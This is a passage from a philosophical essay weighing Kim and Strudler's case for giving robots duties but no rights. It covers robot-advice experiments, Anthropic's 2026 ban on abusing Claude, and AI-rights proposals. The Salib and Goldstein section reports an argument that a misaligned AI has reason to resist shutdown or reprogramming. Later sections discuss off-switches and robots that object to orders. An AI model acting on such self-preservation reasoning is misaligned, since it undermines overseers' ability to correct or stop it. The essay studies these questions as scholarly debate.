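Other researchers have tried using robots to remind people of *their* roles. In *Robots as Moral Advisors* (2021), Boyoung Kim (not the Kim of Kim and Strudler), Wen and colleagues tested whether a robot's advice could stop people from cheating. They analysed results from 199 American online workers, who watched videos of a small humanoid robot called NAO, rolled a virtual die in private and were asked to report the first number they rolled. Reporting a five paid 90 cents, lower numbers paid less and a six paid nothing. The robot warned everyone that the more they claimed, the less there would be for the next participant.

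The robot then told one group that cheating was morally wrong and another that cheating would make them cheaters. It gave a third group Confucian role-based advice, saying that a good member of their community of workers wouldn't cheat at the others' expense. A fourth group got no advice.

If everyone had been honest, about 17 per cent would have reported a five. In fact 35 per cent did so without advice, 38 per cent after hearing that cheating was wrong, 43 per cent after the role-based advice and 48 per cent after the warning about becoming a cheater. None of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it found no evidence that the role-based advice helped.

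In a follow-up, *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior*, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) had either a robot or a human give participants moral advice. Role-based advice reduced cheating when it came from a human, but none of the robot's advice did. This suggests that people may not yet accept a robot as someone who can remind them of their duties.

A later experiment was more favourable. In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot’s advice*, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) had a robot meet 61 students in a laboratory and encourage them to donate lottery tickets to help other students. The median donation was seven of nine tickets after role-based advice and four after advice about moral principles. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = .048, one-tailed), and there was no group without advice. The role-based message also described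 the people in need as friends, which might have raised donations by itself.

These experiments don't directly test Kim and Strudler's thesis either, because they show how people respond to talk about roles, and a robot can talk that way without having a role.

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) bears more directly on whether people think robots have obligations. Participants read about a repairman who must decide whether to divert a runaway mine train, killing one miner to save four, and who asks an assistant for advice. Of the 370 people who read about a robot assistant, 38.9 per cent rejected the idea of blaming a robot at all. Among the participants left after these people and some others were excluded, the robot got more blame than a human assistant did. Kim and Strudler say that rites work only if humans and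 robots recognise each other as teammates. A teammate is someone you can blame for letting the team down, and many people don't yet see robots that way.

### Anthropic's ban on cruelty

People can restrain themselves towards an AI without giving it rights or settling whether it can take part in rites. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on abusive behaviour towards its models, in force since 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the rules ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", but only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and model testing are still allowed. Anthropic enforces the ban mainly by having Claude end the conversation, according to Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who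 bully Claude* (2026).

Anthropic's rule for Claude is almost the same as Kim and Strudler's for the robot Atlas. A researcher may put Claude under pressure to learn how it behaves, just as an engineer may kick Atlas to test its balance, but neither may do it for fun. Users owe it to Anthropic to follow this policy, much as drivers in Feinberg's Nowheresville owe it to the law to stop at red lights, so the ban doesn't give Claude a claim-right.

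Unlike Atlas, Claude can respond to a user's abuse by leaving, which a bystander can't do on its behalf. This looks a little like Matt's special standing, but Claude can leave only because Anthropic lets it, and Anthropic could take the ability away.

The ban also gives less support to rites than to restraint. Goa points out that in August 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude's ability to end conversations as part of its work on "potential model welfare", which concerns whether things can go well or badly for the model. That reason would apply even if Claude understood nothing about rites. In Kim and Strudler's 2012 terms, it is closer to compassion than to respect.

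## Do rights make people and robots adversaries, and can rites replace them?

Anthropic's ban protects Claude without giving it rights, but that doesn't show that giving it rights would be a mistake. Kim and Strudler think it would be, because they consider rights inherently adversarial. In their view, giving robots rights turns them into competitors whose claims will clash with human claims, and somebody has to decide who wins. They fear this could lead to a "perpetual war" between robots and humans, or at least encourage people to imagine one.

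Kim and Strudler also say that talk of rights misdescribes robots, because robots hardly ever act alone. A care robot, for example, works with the residents of a nursing home, but on the rights view it is a separate individual. This complaint is weak, because a claim-right is itself a relation between two parties, and the residents have rights against nurses they see every day.

### The spouse who won't wash up

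Suppose your spouse asks you to wash the dishes and you answer that you have a right not to. Kim and Strudler say your spouse will hope this isn't your real reason, because you could say the same to a stranger.

Kim and Strudler call the mistake "one thought too many", a phrase from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. She would hope that he saves her simply because she is his wife. If he also reasons that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has one thought too many.

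But Williams was criticizing the husband's motive, not denying that he may save his wife. Similarly, it is cold to cite your rights over the washing-up, but that doesn't mean you would be better off without any. A woman needs rights against a husband who hits her or empties her savings account, and a happily married woman has the same rights even if she never mentions them. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1988 that spouses need rights to fall back on if affection fails. The example might show that a robot should seldom bring up its rights, but Kim and Strudler need it to show much more than that.

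Kim and Strudler also accept that claiming a right does not necessarily harm a relationship that was never intimate, and few people are intimate with a robot.

### Does economics make people selfish?

Kim and Strudler's second argument doesn't depend on marriage. A new theory about people can change how they behave, whereas a new theory in physics doesn't change how the planets move. Kim and Strudler say that learning economics, for example, can make people less cooperative. Learning to think of robots as holders of rights might have the same effect.

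The evidence they seem to have in mind comes from *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993), in which students played a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Two players chose privately whether to cooperate or defect. Each got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, she got $3 and her partner got nothing. Each player therefore earned a dollar more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected.

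Economics majors defected in 60.4 per cent of their choices and other students in 38.8 per cent. Some of this gap arose because men defected more often than women, but Frank and colleagues still found a gap of about 17 percentage points after controlling for sex, year of study and the version of the game.

This doesn't show that economics made anyone selfish, since selfish people may choose to study it. Frank and colleagues therefore compared students at different stages. Among students of other subjects, the defection rate was 53.7 per cent in the first two years and 40.2 per cent in the last two. Among economics majors it barely fell, from 73.7 to 70.0 per cent. They also asked students at the start and end of a semester whether they would report a billing error in their favour or return a lost envelope with $100 in it. More students moved towards dishonest answers in an economics class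 that stressed the prisoner's dilemma than in an astronomy class. Frank and colleagues called this causal evidence "clearly less compelling" than their evidence that the two groups differ.

Later studies disagree about the cause. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, answered that researchers should look at what economics students do outside the laboratory. Frey and Meier (2003) report that Yezer and his coauthors even claimed economics students were "substantially more cooperative" than other students. Frey and Meier's own data on students' charitable giving pointed mainly to selection. Bauman and Rose's study of donations, as summarized by Ifcher and Zarghamee, found that training affected only students who took economics courses without majoring in the subject.

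*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) describes an experiment in which 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst played games for money before and after a course in either microeconomics or nutrition. The economics students were slightly less generous at the start, but the two groups changed by similar amounts. In *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) followed more than 900 business and economics students over a longer period and found that they did become less prosocial than a comparable group.

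*Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) reports both effects in data collected in Berlin in 2010. In games where students divided money with a stranger, new business students were about twice as likely as new social-work students to keep everything, and business students near the end of their degree were about three times as likely. However, the new and advanced students were different people, so they may have differed from the start.

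Economics may therefore make some students a little more selfish, but Kim and Strudler can't treat this as settled. Even if it were, it would show the effect of learning a model of self-interested people, not a theory of rights. Someone who learns that Atlas has a right not to be kicked learns to restrain herself. Kim and Strudler need evidence for their worry that rights will encourage people to arrange everything around the robot's interests. A better test would be to tell some people that a robot has rights and others that it is their teammate, and compare how the two groups treat it.

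Another of Frank and colleagues' results supports Kim and Strudler's argument better than the one about economics. In some of the games, players could promise each other to cooperate. Nobody could enforce the promises, because nobody could find out who had broken one, yet only 28.6 per cent of economics majors and 25.9 per cent of the others defected. Longer conversations without promises made much less difference. Two people who look at each other and give their word are performing something very like a rite. But a defender of rights can also use this result, because a promise normally gives the other person a claim to have it kept.

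### Contracts with machines

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that some rights would make conflict with AI less likely. They mean future systems that can carry out long-term plans at least as well as people and that have goals people don't share. The law now treats AI systems as their makers' property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals, for example, will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI can't achieve its goals once the company switches it off or reprograms it, so it has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to attack first. Both sides are then in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by attacking, no matter what the other does.

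Salib and Goldstein propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI supplying a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. They could not enforce a treaty in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. In a small bargain, each side gives up something it values less than what it gets, and if both expect many such trades, destroying the other means losing all of them.

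If this is right, Kim and Strudler are wrong to think that rights in general set people against robots. Lawsuits are adversarial, but people often sue each other when they might otherwise fight. Contracts also have an advantage over rites because they don't require the two sides to want the same thing. Kim and Strudler's team needs a shared purpose, and the AI that Salib and Goldstein fear shares no purpose with us.

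The argument depends on people still having something to sell when machines can do most work better. Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to sell for longer than many expect, because even a party that is worse at everything can profitably specialise in what it is least bad at. The argument also depends on the AI gaining more from trade than from taking what it wants. Salib and Goldstein say the rights they propose are no panacea.

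They reject giving AI systems duties without rights, the option closest to Kim and Strudler's. A misaligned system already expects its owner to switch it off, so the threat of punishment adds little. Kim and Strudler could reply that a true rites-bearer needs no threats because it cares about doing its part, but a machine like that wouldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma with us.

### An off-switch for a rights-holder

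Many opponents of AI rights worry that such rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous machine. In *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), Hoel and Aguirre argue against AI personhood altogether. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) think that even an AI with a fundamental right to continue existing could be subject to a compulsory off-switch. They don't think any current system qualifies for that right, and they don't recommend building one that would.

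Alexander and Simon's argument depends on the difference between switching an AI system off and destroying it. A system can resume where it stopped if its owner stores its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state. Switching it off therefore restricts its liberty without ending its existence, and the law already lets states restrict human liberty for public safety, as in quarantine. Alexander and Simon imagine a trusted AI without personhood that watches for danger and suspends a suspect system. A board of humans and AI persons then reviews the case. Because the suspended system is unconscious, an agent it chose beforehand speaks for it. The government may have to justify each extension of the suspension.

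This is a good answer to the fear that rights would rule out an off-switch. Kim and Strudler would point out that a hearing with an advocate for the accused is just as adversarial. Alexander and Simon reply that conflicts between rights are normal and that people cooperate better when they have a fair way to settle them. They add that a machine loses less by letting people switch it off if the law guarantees that it will be switched on again.

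Salib and Goldstein doubt that such guarantees would work, because people can't credibly promise to keep honouring a right against shutdown as AI grows more powerful. They think contracts are different because both sides gain by keeping them. So even those who expect rights to reduce conflict disagree about which rights would do it. Their predictions, like Kim and Strudler's prediction that rights would cause conflict, concern machines that don't yet exist.

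### Who pays when a robot fails in its duty?

Suppose Atlas is working at a wrecked power plant and drops a steel beam on a survivor. Kim and Strudler can say that Atlas failed to meet its role obligation. But the survivor will want somebody to pay her hospital bills, and a robot that can't own anything can't pay them.

The simplest solution is to hold the manufacturer or operator liable, as the law already can. The robot's obligation then has no legal effect, except perhaps as a standard for judging whether its makers built it well. If the law makes the robot liable instead of its makers, it protects the makers at the survivor's expense. Birhane and colleagues' warning that corporate rights have mostly served the powerful also applies here, even though the robot would have only duties.

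A thing can be liable without having rights. In admiralty law, for example, someone with a claim can sue the ship itself, and the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. This works because the owner bears the loss. A damaged rescue robot may not sell for enough to pay for anyone's treatment, so its owner would also need insurance.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems and can take apart. A society could, for instance, give an AI trader an identity that courts can sanction without deciding whether the trader is conscious. On this view, Kim and Strudler's proposal is one possible bundle, with duties but no rights. Kim and Strudler would still need to say which problem their bundle solves, and it doesn't solve the survivor's problem.

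Another difficulty is which robots could have duties. Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI would count as a person only if it could, among other things, take responsibility for its actions and make and keep promises. A robot that understood its role obligations and chose to honour them would already meet much of this standard, so some non-functionalists would also find it hard to deny it rights.

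### Rights as a second best

Near the end of their article, Kim and Strudler admit that the Confucian model suits only families, clans and other communities in which people have roles. Elsewhere, they write, "we should retreat to the notion of individual rights." They quote the philosopher Jiwei Ci, who says that people raised on the Confucian idea of human relations would be "socially and ethically at sea" among strangers. Yet they conclude that the law should give robots role obligations and no rights, and they make no exception for robots outside a team.

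Both men had argued about this limit before, in the case of human workers. In *Confucian Skepticism about Workplace Rights*, Strudler defended rights for workplaces full of conflict, where he thought even Confucians needed them. Adam Bailey objected in *Dialogue* (2011) by comparing Confucian community to Kant's kingdom of ends, an imagined society in which everyone treats everyone else as an end. Kantians should act as members of that society even though it doesn't exist, and Bailey thought Confucians should likewise act as members of their ideal community.

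Kim addressed the question in *Confucian Ethics and Labor Rights* (2014), where he defended workers' rights as a fallback that Confucians have their own reasons to accept when relationships fall short of the ideal. He also rejected the claim by Ci that he and Strudler later quoted to support their limit.

These positions have different implications for robots. Bailey's would support refusing them rights everywhere, but he would see no reason to fall back on rights among strangers. If rights are a second best when harmony fails, as Kim argued in 2014, a robot with moral status seems to need them as much as a worker does. The 2023 article falls back on rights among strangers but refuses them to robots, so a robot outside a team has neither rites nor rights.

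Kim and Strudler could say that only humans fall back on rights, because a worker has a life of her own to protect, while a robot's good still depends on what people want from it. That distinction would be reasonable, but it would make rights depend on what kind of thing a robot is, a question the appeal to rites was meant to avoid. It would also no longer hold if robots came to have interests of their own.

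### The robot in charge of the warehouse

In Kim and Strudler's example of a robot with authority, a robot in an Amazon warehouse tells workers how to move packages, and the workers defer to it. Kim and Strudler say that Confucius, Mencius and Xunzi thought leaders had to earn their authority. A leader earns it by being competent and committed to creating value for everyone involved, and loses it by failing at this. On this view, the robot should give the orders if it is the worthier participant. Workers must be encouraged to object when its authority becomes illegitimate, and engineers must design robots that can object to human orders.

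This account of authority is attractive, but Kim and Strudler apply it less strictly than it requires. They call the robot competent and committed because it serves the purpose of the interaction, which includes efficiency. But a robot could be extremely efficient and still wear out the people it directs, creating value for Amazon at their expense. Such a robot has no authority by the Confucian test.

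Suppose a worker with an injured back says that the robot's pace is hurting her. If she can only object, the robot may record her objection and send the next package. She needs to be able to stop work without losing her job, which people usually call a right. Strudler thought even Confucians needed rights in this sort of workplace, and nothing in the 2023 article rules them out for her.

The robot is supposed to be able to object to orders, which would be pointless if nobody had to listen. If its managers have a duty to listen, it has a right to be heard, one of the procedural rights that Alexander and Simon list. If they listen only because it is useful, as a driver checks a warning light, the robot has no such right, and its ability to object doesn't show whether it has moral status.

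The example also weakens the argument that rites make people safer. Kim and Strudler recommend rites partly because rites reduce the risk that robots will "dictate to, or fight with, humans". Yet in their example a robot directs humans, and they don't say who decides when the robot has lost its authority or how anyone removes the robot.

### A stranger kicks a delivery robot

A stranger kicks over a delivery robot on the pavement. He isn't testing its balance, and he and the robot aren't working on anything together. The engineer in the rehearsal failed to do her part, but this man doesn't seem to have one. The delivery company can complain about damage to its property, but it could make the same complaint if he had kicked its van.

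Kim and Strudler ask how people and robots can become teammates if one side doesn't recognise the other. They answer that rites themselves create this recognition. Strangers who go through a rite together come to see that they belong to a group, and people could bring robots into their groups in the same way. Kim and Strudler leave the question of which rites work best to experiments.

Rites do sometimes make people feel like teammates. A new employee whose colleagues take her to lunch on her first day may well feel like a member of the team afterwards. But she agreed to take part, which the man on the pavement hasn't done, and people need protection most from those who refuse to join in. If he had kicked a human courier, nobody would say that the two of them should first have become teammates. Møllgaard doubts that Confucian ritual can repair the fragmentation of modern societies at all,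 and a busy street is a fair example of that fragmentation.

Robots may also refuse to act as teammates. Kim and Strudler hope that engineers can build machines that imitate the human ability to recognise a team and accept a role in it. They call this a "moonshot", and until it succeeds, rites can't protect people from a robot that doesn't see them as teammates.

Kim and Strudler could strengthen their argument by conceding less to Ci. Strangers on a pavement already have rites. They step aside for each other, apologise when they collide and hold doors, mostly without sharing any common project. The man who kicks the robot breaks these customs whether or not he belongs to its team. On this account, rites extend beyond families and workplaces, as Kim's 2014 rejection of Ci would suggest. Kim and Strudler would still have to explain why the custom of not kicking others covers a delivery robot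 but not a litter bin. The fact that the robot moves out of people's way only begins to explain the difference.
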